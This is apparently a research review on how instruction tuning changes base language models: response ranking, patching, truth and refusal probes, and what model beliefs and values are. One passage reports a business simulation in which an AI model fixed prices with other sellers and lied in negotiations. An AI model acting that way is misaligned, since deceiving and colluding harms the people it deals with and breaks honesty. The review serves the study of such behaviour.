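If base models already connect instructions with responses, why don't they answer? Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that a base model prefers the right response to other responses, but prefers many things that aren't responses at all to any of them. Their response-ranking test checks the first half of this. Take two instructions at random, each with its own good response. The model passes on that pair if

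$$p_\theta(\text{response}\mid\text{instruction})>p_\theta(\text{response}'\mid\text{instruction})$$

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. Guessing would pass half the time.

An invented case shows how a model can pass and still be useless. Suppose the instruction is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and the other instruction asks how to change a bicycle tyre. Treat each kind of continuation as a single option:

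| Continuation of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" | Base model | After response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| more requests for recipes | 0.70000 | 0.064 |
| forum chatter, links, adverts | 0.29899 | 0.027 |
| a tiramisu recipe | 0.00100 | 0.900 |
| steps for changing a tyre | 0.00001 | 0.009 |

The base model gives the recipe 100 times the probability of the tyre instructions, so it passes. But its most probable continuation is another request, and it would write the recipe only about once in 1,000 samples. In the right-hand column, both answers have become 900 times as probable. This change doesn't depend on which answer goes with which request, and the recipe is still 100 times as probable as the tyre instructions, but the model now usually writes the recipe.

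In the real test, the Llama-2-7B base model passed on 80.4% of pairs and its instruction-tuned version on 77.4%. The OLMo figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, tuning did not improve either model's ability to identify which response fits.

The test is easy, however. The wrong response answers an unrelated question, so matching the topic will often be enough. A model could pass every time and still have no preference between a correct recipe and a bad one, or between a case for compulsory voting and a case against it. The test also doesn't correct for length, so a short wrong response can score higher than a long right one, which may partly explain why neither model comes close to 100%.

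The result is similar for a harder skill, keeping track of things in a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compared OLMo 2 base and tuned models on this skill. Tuning raised scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when the models had to answer questions about the story. On an implicit measure of the same skill, tuning brought no consistent gain, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The improvement was in the models' ability to report the information in an answer.

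### Poems, sums, chess and three rules

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good responses. Hewitt and colleagues next removed that variety with single-task finetuning, which trains a base model on one narrow kind of pair, such as poem titles with poems. They then gave the models general requests. The table shows how often each model beat the version tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
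|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 grade-school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems wrote verse for requests that resembled its training data, but answered others in prose. When asked how US states got their names, for example, it explained that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers. The maths model also gave ordinary answers, but tended to finish them with the four hash signs and a number that end every solution in its training set.

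The chess-trained models were the exception. They replied to nearly everything with a chess game, perhaps because games open with one of very few moves, which makes it easy to learn to start every response with the same few tokens. So narrow training doesn't always bring out instruction following, and it can also hide the ability.

Hewitt and colleagues then did without training altogether. They wrote three rules that add up to a score *r* for each candidate token *w*, given the text so far *x*, and used the scores to adjust the base model's probabilities:

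$$p_{\text{adapted}}(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{\,r(w,x)}$$

A score of zero leaves a token's weight unchanged, +1 multiplies it by 2.7, and −6 divides it by about 400. One rule steadily raises the score of the end-of-text marker as the response gets longer, so that the model stops. Another subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already used, which discourages repetition. The last rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout the response. For example, it lowers the scores of "should", "I" and the angle brackets used in the chat template, and slightly raises those of list and heading marks.

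With the rules, the Llama-2-7B base model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won after the best narrow training. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules contain no information about any subject, so the link between question and answer must come from the base model. But people had to find the rules by trial and error on a separate set of prompts, and the answers are often mediocre. Hewitt and colleagues say only one of the three answers they print is really good.

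For all these win rates, a language model compared responses with those of a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about 1,000 examples. They show that the base models now answer requests, but are weak evidence of how well they do so.

### When the gain is only the answer format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, raise the possibility that some of the measured gain comes from neither teaching nor eliciting skill at the task. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions with altered task definitions. For classification tasks, they cut each definition down to the list of permitted labels, and for tasks with free-text answers, they deleted it. The resulting models did almost as well as those tuned on the full definitions. In a second experiment, they replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had the right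 form but a wrong answer. This made almost no difference with 50 or fewer training items per task.

Their clearest result comes from comparing the model with a baseline that picks one of the permitted labels at random. The baseline scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. The untuned model scored 12.8%, largely because only 27% of its outputs were permitted labels. After tuning on a single item per task, 97% of its outputs were permitted labels and its accuracy was 43%, about the same as the baseline, so it had learned to guess in the right format. Tuning on 200 items per task raised accuracy to 52%, so some of the later gain came from doing the tasks better.

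The experiment with definitions is weaker evidence than it looks, because its prompts also included two solved examples, from which a model could work out the task without a definition. In a later test by Kung and Peng, a model did make use of definitions. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, scored 44.4 on the free-text tasks with full definitions and 34.8 without them.

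Answer format can hide a model's ability as well as make it look greater than it is. T0 scored 34.0% on the classification tasks, below random guessing, because many of its answers weren't permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the labels, it scored 51.3%. A difference in format can likewise look like a change of view when a researcher compares a base model with a tuned one on a multiple-choice survey, so it helps to check first how often each model picks one of the options and what a random respondent would score.

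### Reasoning is a harder case

The best evidence that instruction tuning teaches an ability comes from maths. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples and found that accuracy rose as a power law, with no early plateau. When they sorted a Llama 3 model's mistakes by type, they found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more.

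They also tuned two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 1,000 examples each, one on the LIMA data and one on maths problems. On the GSM8K maths test, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers in pairs, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time, rewarding a chatty style over correct answers. Much of the evidence for elicitation consists of preference judgements like these, so it supports claims about manner and relevance much better than claims about competence.

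Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is shallow. They trained only the final layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the chat version. That layer turns the network's internal state into scores for the next token, so changing it can alter the choice of words but not the earlier processing. The retrained model reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on tests of toxic and unsafe output and, on average, 78% of its gain in truthfulness and 58% of its gain in maths. In one example, it set out a shopping sum in the chat model's orderly way but added up the prices wrongly.

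Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the token comparison between a base model and a model trained to write long chains of reasoning. The two models' disagreement fell at first to about 20% of positions, then rose to around 30% and stayed there, whereas Lin and colleagues had seen it fade. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. The reasoning model was about twenty times the size of the base model, but size doesn't explain the result, because a small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. However, the disagreements were mostly over cues such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences. These may prompt the model to use skills it already has, so the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion.

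Part of this dispute is about words. Raghavendra and colleagues took the superficial alignment hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a version that doesn't require this. They ask how much information one must add to a model to reach a given score:

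$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here *T* is a task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters, and *P* a program that may use the model. The program contains whatever is needed to adapt the model, such as a compressed prompt, a small training set or some extra weights, and its length is counted in bits. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper bounds on it.

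On GSM8K, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that small holds far too little information to teach a model arithmetic. The best scores on IFEval required much more, about 1.25 megabytes, which fits the finding that exact compliance needs broad data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Before it, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best maths score. After it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference, and SmolLM3's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. They describe the drop in program length as post-training resurfacing what pretraining had taught. The rise in the best score looks more like teaching, at least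 relative to every method they tried. Both results are confounded because the models' post-training data included the training data for both benchmarks.

### Instructions already in the pretraining text

Instruction tuning can bring out the ability to answer instructions only if the model learned it in pretraining. An and colleagues suggest it could have learned this from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer threads, which are often included in pretraining data. LIMA's training set also drew on Stack Exchange.

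Deliberately added instruction data is more of a problem, because a "base" model that has already had some instruction tuning will respond to a little more tuning. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule out such data for Llama-2-7B. They included OLMo-7B because its developers had not intentionally added any, and the results were similar. Instruction data is therefore unlikely to explain their findings, but it would be a more likely explanation if someone repeated the experiments on Olmo 3 Base.

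### What elicitation means for opinions

There is strong evidence that instruction tuning brings out a general ability to answer requests that the base model already has, at least in models of about 7 billion parameters or more. The main evidence is that models can answer requests in general even after training that doesn't pair requests with responses, or that covers very few kinds of request. Tuning probably both teaches and brings out the ability to comply exactly with detailed constraints and the ability to reason in several steps, but nobody has measured well how much it does of each.

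A tuned model's opinions can differ from the base model's even if tuning only raises the probability of answers the base model could already give. Suppose a base model, asked whether voting should be compulsory, produces an argument for yes 0.4% of the time, an argument for no 0.6% of the time, and otherwise text that doesn't answer the question. If tuning makes both kinds of answer 96 times as likely, the tuned model answers yes 38% of the time and no 58% of the time, so the base model's leaning survives. If the training responses instead make yes 150 times as likely and no only 60 times as likely, the tuned model answers yes 60% of the time and no 36% of the time, which reverses the result of the survey.

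Some of the experiments suggest that changes of this sort need little training. When An and colleagues added between 100 and 500 refusals to their response-only training, without the unsafe requests that had prompted them, the models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on the full pairs. Lin and colleagues found that words of refusal and caution were among the tokens shifted most often. Chen and colleagues reproduced all of the safety gains by adjusting the final layer. A change can be superficial in the technical sense, meaning that it needs little data and leaves most of the network unchanged, and still determine what a model says on a moral question.

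A tuned model's reply is therefore decent evidence that its base model already had the knowledge and abilities needed to produce it. The elicitation experiments didn't test whether the base model was more likely to give that reply than the alternatives.

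## What instruction tuning changes inside the network

The elicitation experiments judged models by the text they wrote or the responses they ranked highest. Researchers can also compare the internal states of a base model and its tuned version as they compute an answer. If these states are similar, a method that reads beliefs from one model's internal states might also work on the other. It would also depend less on how well a model answers questions.

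### Layers, heads and patching

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its state, which a stack of layers updates one layer at a time. In each layer, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current token's state. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately. The final state of the last token determines the probabilities for the next one. Because heads draw only on earlier tokens, a state can reflect only the text up to and including its own token.

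Activation patching tests what a particular internal state contributes by copying it from one run of a model into another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to find where models store facts. They recorded a model's states as it processed a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt began with four solved examples so that the model would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". In a third run, they repeated the false statement but replaced the state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the true statement. If a single swap changes the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", the answer depends on information in that state. Repeating the swap for every token and layer maps where that information is stored.

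The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version were almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.98 on each of seven sets of statements. But Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing them, which hides small differences. They also found that copying a state from the base model into the tuned model's run almost always restored the right answer, while copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned model could evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but tuning had also added some that the base model could not use.

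### Where a model holds the instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) applied patching to instructions. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each available as a base model, after supervised tuning and after DPO. Some tasks put different instructions before the same word. For example, the model had to name an animal's typical colour or say whether the same animal can fly.

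Bigoulaeva and colleagues first gave the model an instruction and an animal. In a second run, they replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token, so nothing in the prompt showed what to do with the animal. They then overwrote the filler's state with the first run's state for the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. This raised the rank of the right answer, so the last token's state holds a usable summary of the instruction, which they call an instruction vector. The animal comes later in the prompt, so the model must form this summary before it processes the animal.

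Patching two layers at once often helped more than the separate effects of the two would suggest. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the effect by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.02 for fiftieth. Take an invented case in which the answer starts in fiftieth place. Patching layer 3 alone moves it to 25th, a gain of 0.02, and patching layer 7 alone moves it to 20th, a gain of 0.03. If patching both moves it to second, the gain is 0.48, far more than the sum of 0.05. In symbols, with *f* for the gain,

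$$f(i\text{ and }j)\ge f(i)+f(j)$$

One possible explanation is that later tokens use the summary in stages. The information that the animal's token takes from the full stop in an early layer may determine what it can use from the full stop in a later layer, so the full stop's state in either layer is of little use without its state in the other. If so, any method that tests one component at a time could miss a component that matters only in combination.

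The statistical support for the effect is weaker than it looks. For the ten best layer choices per task, Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored each sample 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it did not, then ran a t-test. The published figures fit a test that compared the average with 50 instead of 0.5. An average of 0.5 over 100 samples would then give a t statistic of −985, which recurs throughout their tables, and the test would report significance whatever the data. The published t statistics imply that the inequality held in 39% of samples for layers 3 and 7 of the smaller supervised model on the flying task, and in 96% for layers 7 and 18 of the larger base model on a task about antonyms. The effect is probably real in some cases, but not as general as the paper claims.

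Base models form these summaries too. Bigoulaeva and colleagues took 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal states which of eight tasks each rewording belonged to. The probe was right more than 98% of the time for both base and tuned models. The tasks differ in subject as well as in what the model must do, so vocabulary may explain some of the probe's accuracy.

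Bigoulaeva and colleagues claim that only tuned models use the summary to select what happens next. In the 1-billion-parameter models, they traced routes from each prompt token to the answer, following only the strongest attention links. Many of the useful routes began at the instruction's last token. Different instructions activated much the same attention heads in the early layers but different ones in the later layers, so they describe instruction vectors as "circuit selectors", where a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.

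If base models form the summary but don't use it this way, that would help explain why they can prefer the right response in the response-ranking test and still not write it. But the evidence that selection requires tuning is indirect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found differences between instructions in the base model's later heads too, and most of their models, including base models, could follow most of the instructions. The clearest contrast was on the antonym task, where the most effective layers to patch were mainly early ones in the base model and more often included late ones after tuning.

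Older models give some independent support. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured how attention within a sentence changes when a request to translate or paraphrase the sentence comes before it. In the base LLaMA, attention changed mostly in the shallower layers. In Alpaca and Vicuna, which are both tuned from LLaMA, the change stayed large or grew in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of the next word. A prefix of five random words didn't have this effect.

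A count of neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, also suggests continuity. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) identified the neurons most often active while a model processes an instruction. The spread of these neurons across layers stayed broadly the same after tuning, though the tuned models had more specialised ones. Frequent activity doesn't prove that a neuron helps the model follow the instruction, so this is weaker evidence than patching.

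### How much a response depends on the instruction

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, asked which words of a prompt influence the response. They define the importance of a prompt word *x<sub>n</sub>* for a response word *y<sub>m</sub>* as the drop in the response word's probability when the prompt word is missing:

$$I_{n,m}=p(y_m\mid Z_m)-p(y_m\mid Z_m\text{ without }x_n)$$

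Here *Z<sub>m</sub>* is the prompt plus the response up to that point. Removing every word in turn would take too long, so they estimated the drop from the slope of the probability with respect to each word's numerical representation.

They then combined each prompt word's scores into a density, which is higher when the word's influence is spread over many response words. Before normalisation, a word that affects one response word has a density of 1, and a word that affects 16 equally has a density of 8. The average density of instruction words was higher in Vicuna than in LLaMA on all three sets of prompts, including the LIMA test prompts, where it was 1.56 against 1.27. On these prompts, Vicuna's average was 1.62 for responses that followed the instruction and 1.28 for those that didn't, which is about the same as LLaMA's average for all responses.

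The distributions behind these averages overlap a lot, with standard deviations of around 0.5. Wu and colleagues also analysed each model on its own responses. A response that carries out an instruction will depend on it more than one that drifts off the subject, so the measure can't establish that stronger dependence causes the model to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues found a related change in the attention heads, which captured more associations between words and instruction verbs after tuning, especially in the lower and middle layers.

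### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A model can take an answer from its prompt or from what it learned in training. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied what happens when the two conflict, using matched pairs from three families. In the terse version of their test, a false sentence comes first and the prompt breaks off where its last word would be repeated:

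> Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of

In the longer version, a coherent passage presents the same falsehood with invented evidence, such as the claim that an NBA team selected Messi. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt.

| Model pair | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
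| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to repeat a bare falsehood. It barely changed how Llama and Gemma responded to the passage, but Qwen's rate fell by 12 points. The prompt doesn't ask the model to accept the false sentence, so training models to do what users want need not make them more likely to accept it.

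Pandere and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. Earlier research had identified context heads, which favour the answer in the prompt, and memory heads, which favour the stored one. Pandere's team scored every head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the two answers, and compared the top-scoring heads in each base model with those in its tuned version. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either, so two lists of ten that share nine heads score 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlap was 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma, far above chance. The most important connections between components overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61.

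These scores are approximations, so Pandere and colleagues also tested the heads by suppressing them. Suppressing the five strongest context heads lowered the base models' rate of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network changed it by 3 points or less on average. In the tuned models, suppressing the context heads lowered the rate by 10 to 34 points, a smaller drop partly because these models gave fewer false answers to begin with. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing heads act and doesn't build a new circuit. They expect methods for steering a base model through these heads to work on its tuned version, but they did not test this.

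The fall in false answers could also reflect a change in how tuned models handle repetition. The terse prompt repeats a sentence almost word for word, so a base model could complete it by copying, without weighing one source against another. Ren and Wang (2026) provide evidence of such a change in *Automatic or Controlled?*. They had 15 models from five families sort words into living and nonliving things, with each word appearing four times. Repetition made all seven base models markedly more confident in the right category, however many other words came between the repeats. The effect was weaker in most tuned models and often faded with distance, and in two it reversed. When Ren and Wang disabled the attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word, the benefit of repetition fell sharply only in the base models.

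Ren and Wang's result is inconsistent with a general claim that tuning leaves circuits unchanged. The two studies used different tasks, so the same heads could resolve conflicts over facts in both base and tuned models, even if repeated words affect the two differently. Pandere and colleagues also used small models, asked mostly about athletes, and gave the tuned models raw text without a chat template.

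A base model and its tuned version can answer a factual question differently even when both store the same fact. In Pandere and colleagues' test, the difference depended on how the prompt presented a falsehood. Few-shot examples and interview transcripts also add text to the prompt that may influence a base model more than a tuned one, so researchers measuring beliefs should vary that text before treating a difference in answers as a difference in belief.

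### Truth, refusal and confidence

A truth probe is a way to measure belief without relying on the model's answer. Du and colleagues built one by averaging a model's states over true statements and over false ones, and subtracting:

$$t=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{true}}}h(s)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s\in D_{\text{false}}}h(s)$$

Here *h*(*s*) is the state at the last token of a prompt containing statement *s*, and *D*<sub>true</sub> and *D*<sub>false</sub> are the two sets of statements. The result *t* is a direction in the space of possible states. To classify a new statement, the probe measures how far the statement's state lies along *t*.

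Probes built from the base Llama-3.1-8B model's states also worked on the Instruct model's states, classifying between 81% and 99% of statements correctly across six sets. Each probe was built from the other five sets, so it had to carry over to new subjects as well as to another model. Probes built from the Instruct model's own states did better on three sets and worse on the other three, never by more than four points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the Instruct model's answers between true and false about as well as using the Instruct model's own direction. Mistral models gave similar results.

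Similar internal states alone would be weak evidence that tuning had preserved something, because separately trained models can also have similar states. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, give an example from a set of 2,048 web texts. For one text, they found the ten others with the most similar states in a middle layer of a Llama model. Seven of these were also among the ten closest in a Gemma model from another company. Transferring a probe is a stricter test because the same direction has to mean the same thing in both models. There is no reason to expect this of separately trained models, whose states may not even contain the same number of values.

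Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Removing it from a model's states should stop the model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse any request. They tried three directions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taken from the model itself, its base model, and Tülu 3 SFT, which other developers had tuned from the same base.

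| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Llama Instruct itself | 1% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, while the direction from the other tuned model worked fairly well. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may reflect the difference between harmful and harmless topics more than any tendency to refuse. However, adding the base model's direction to Tülu 3 SFT made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so it did transfer to some extent.

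Post-trained models also tend to be more overconfident than their base models. Du and colleagues checked whether entropy neurons could explain this. These neurons, in the last layer, make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token is most likely. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the added overconfidence. Du and colleagues did not find another cause.

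These results support using a truth probe from one model on its matched partner, at least for simple factual statements and models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, Du and colleagues read the model's internal states just before it answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the probe could partly measure which word the model was about to produce, rather than belief alone.

They also did not look for directions corresponding to political or moral views, and the refusal results show that directions may not transfer from the base model to the tuned one. A researcher who wants to use a base model's probe for such views on the tuned model should first train a second probe on the tuned model's states and check that the two agree.

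## What it can mean for a language model to believe or value something

Du and colleagues' truth probe may partly measure which word a model is about to produce. To distinguish that from belief, we have to decide what a belief in a language model would be. Researchers use "belief" for at least four different things, and a base model and its tuned version can match on one of them and differ on another.

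### Four things called a belief

A researcher can compare the probability a model gives to the text "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false, with the probability it gives to the same sentence about Canberra. This comparison mostly measures what people write, so a widespread mistake can be more probable than the correct statement, and a truth too obvious to write down can be improbable.

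The model's internal states may also contain information about whether the statement is true, which a probe can decode. This information does not necessarily affect what the model writes.

Many studies take a model's answer to a question as its belief. But the answer depends heavily on the prompt. For example, a model writing lines for a confused tourist may well name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

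In the most demanding usage, a model believes something only if it gives the same answer however the question is worded, and acts on that answer. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in a quiz, denies that Sydney is the capital, and sends a traveller who wants to see the federal parliament to Canberra. One belief explains all three responses. This explanation takes what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) recommends it as a practical definition for language models.

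### The sceptical objection and four standards

Some researchers deny that a language model could have beliefs. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote him in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* and reply that his argument confuses the goal of training with the means a system develops to reach it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model might likewise track which statements are true because that helps it predict text.

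This reply shows only that beliefs are possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have none. They also set aside a separate objection, that a system trained on text alone has no connection to the things its words refer to.

Economists can elicit a person's beliefs by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one common rule, someone who reports a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. A person who thinks the event is 70% likely earns the most on average by reporting exactly 70%. A language model can't collect the money, and the offer may not affect its answers, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in its internal states. They propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

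Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions whose answers the model should have learned. Accuracy alone is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested some probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had evidently learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original data.

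Coherence means that the representation treats equivalent sentences alike and works for negations and combinations of sentences. Properties other than truth can also pass this test, such as being something that most Westerners believe. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found that the direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

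The last standard is use, which means that the model uses the representation to produce its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using that belief.

By these standards, Du and colleagues' probe does well on accuracy and fairly well on uniformity, since it also worked on new sets of simple statements. There is also some evidence of use, because moving a model's state along the probe's direction switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE", though this is a narrower kind of use than giving worse advice about the weather.

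Values are harder to test in this way. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" from accuracy tests because there is no settled answer to compare them with. There is also no settled answer to whether voting should be compulsory, so researchers can test a probe of political views for coherence, uniformity and use, but not for accuracy.

### Predicting what a model will do

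Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked only at behaviour. They asked whether a single number, standing for a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment had come out. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision that should depend on that likelihood.

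Nobody can observe the belief *z* directly, so Smolin and Wilder infer it from the answers. They assume that the chance of the model acting on prompt *j* rises with *z*:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the model acts. The constants α and β together set the belief at which the model becomes more likely to act than not, and β alone sets how sharply it switches around that point. For example, with a switching point of 20% and β = 3, a model that puts the risk of kidney disease at 10% would order the test 8% of the time, and one that puts it at 30% would order it 83% of the time.

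Smolin and Wilder fitted these constants on some cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability directly is a good measure for these models, at least on questions of this kind.

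Weaker models did much worse and were more affected by how a decision was framed. One prompt might tell the model to act if the probability exceeds 20%, another that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third that it can take a bet that wins four points or loses one. All three imply the same rule for anyone maximizing the average result, but weaker models often required a higher probability before they would bet. Their decisions still varied with one underlying quantity, so Smolin and Wilder think it reasonable to say that these models have degrees of belief, though they don't hold them directly as probabilities.

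As Smolin and Wilder say, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that these are beliefs. The test would also be hard to apply to base models. It kept a case only if all 16 answers were in a readable format, which ruled out 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. A base model would probably lose far more cases and could look incoherent merely because it follows instructions badly.

### Values a model states and values it acts on

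In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) take their definitions from social science. An attitude is a lasting orientation towards something, and an opinion is its visible expression, although they treat the two as equivalent in the paper. Values apply to many things, belong to groups as well as individuals, and usually change more slowly than attitudes or opinions.

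Researchers measure a model's values in several ways, which can give different results. They can ask for its opinion, make it choose between options and treat the choice as a preference, or give it a task and watch what it does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations, though the same model would very likely have said in a survey that price fixing is wrong.

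The model's conduct, like its survey answer, is ambiguous evidence of its values. The instruction to maximize profit may have overridden a preference for honesty that the model shows elsewhere, or the model may have treated the simulation as a game in which ruthless play was expected. Conduct is therefore better evidence of what a model will do in similar tasks than of what it values in general.

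The word "values" can also refer to the spread of a model's answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues call it emulation when a model answers many times as an individual and the answers together resemble a population's. They distinguish this from estimation, in which the model states what percentage of people would give each answer. If a model says yes to compulsory voting in 60 samples out of 100, this may be a good imitation of a public that is 60% in favour, but it doesn't mean the model moderately supports it. A different model might always say no and still correctly estimate that 60% of people would say yes.

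### Whose beliefs they are

A base model has learned from text by a huge number of writers who disagree with one another. To continue a story, it has to keep track of what each character believes. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent both Linda's false belief and David's true one. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate "personas", and consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the model itself but reasonable to attribute them to its personas.

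Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of 20 questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a language model doesn't commit to one. At each point its answers are compatible with many objects, and each new answer rules some out. If the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, resampling the model's reply may produce a different object each time. On their view, the model similarly keeps a range of possible roles open, and the conversation narrows that range.

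In a footnote to a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) notes that the role-play framing lets people use words like "believes" fairly safely. Someone can say that a character believes something without claiming that the network does. But this leaves open whether the network has beliefs of its own, so it sidesteps the sceptical objection more than it answers it.

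Role play is also a practical problem. If a researcher changes the facts in a prompt and the model's answers change, the model may have changed its belief, started playing a part, or set out to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that these cases are hard to tell apart and that model beliefs depend on context far more than human or animal beliefs do.

A model may not have a single belief even about one question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. A probability from one run therefore partly reflects the reasoning in that run, and researchers need several runs to determine what the model believes.

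### The persona selection model

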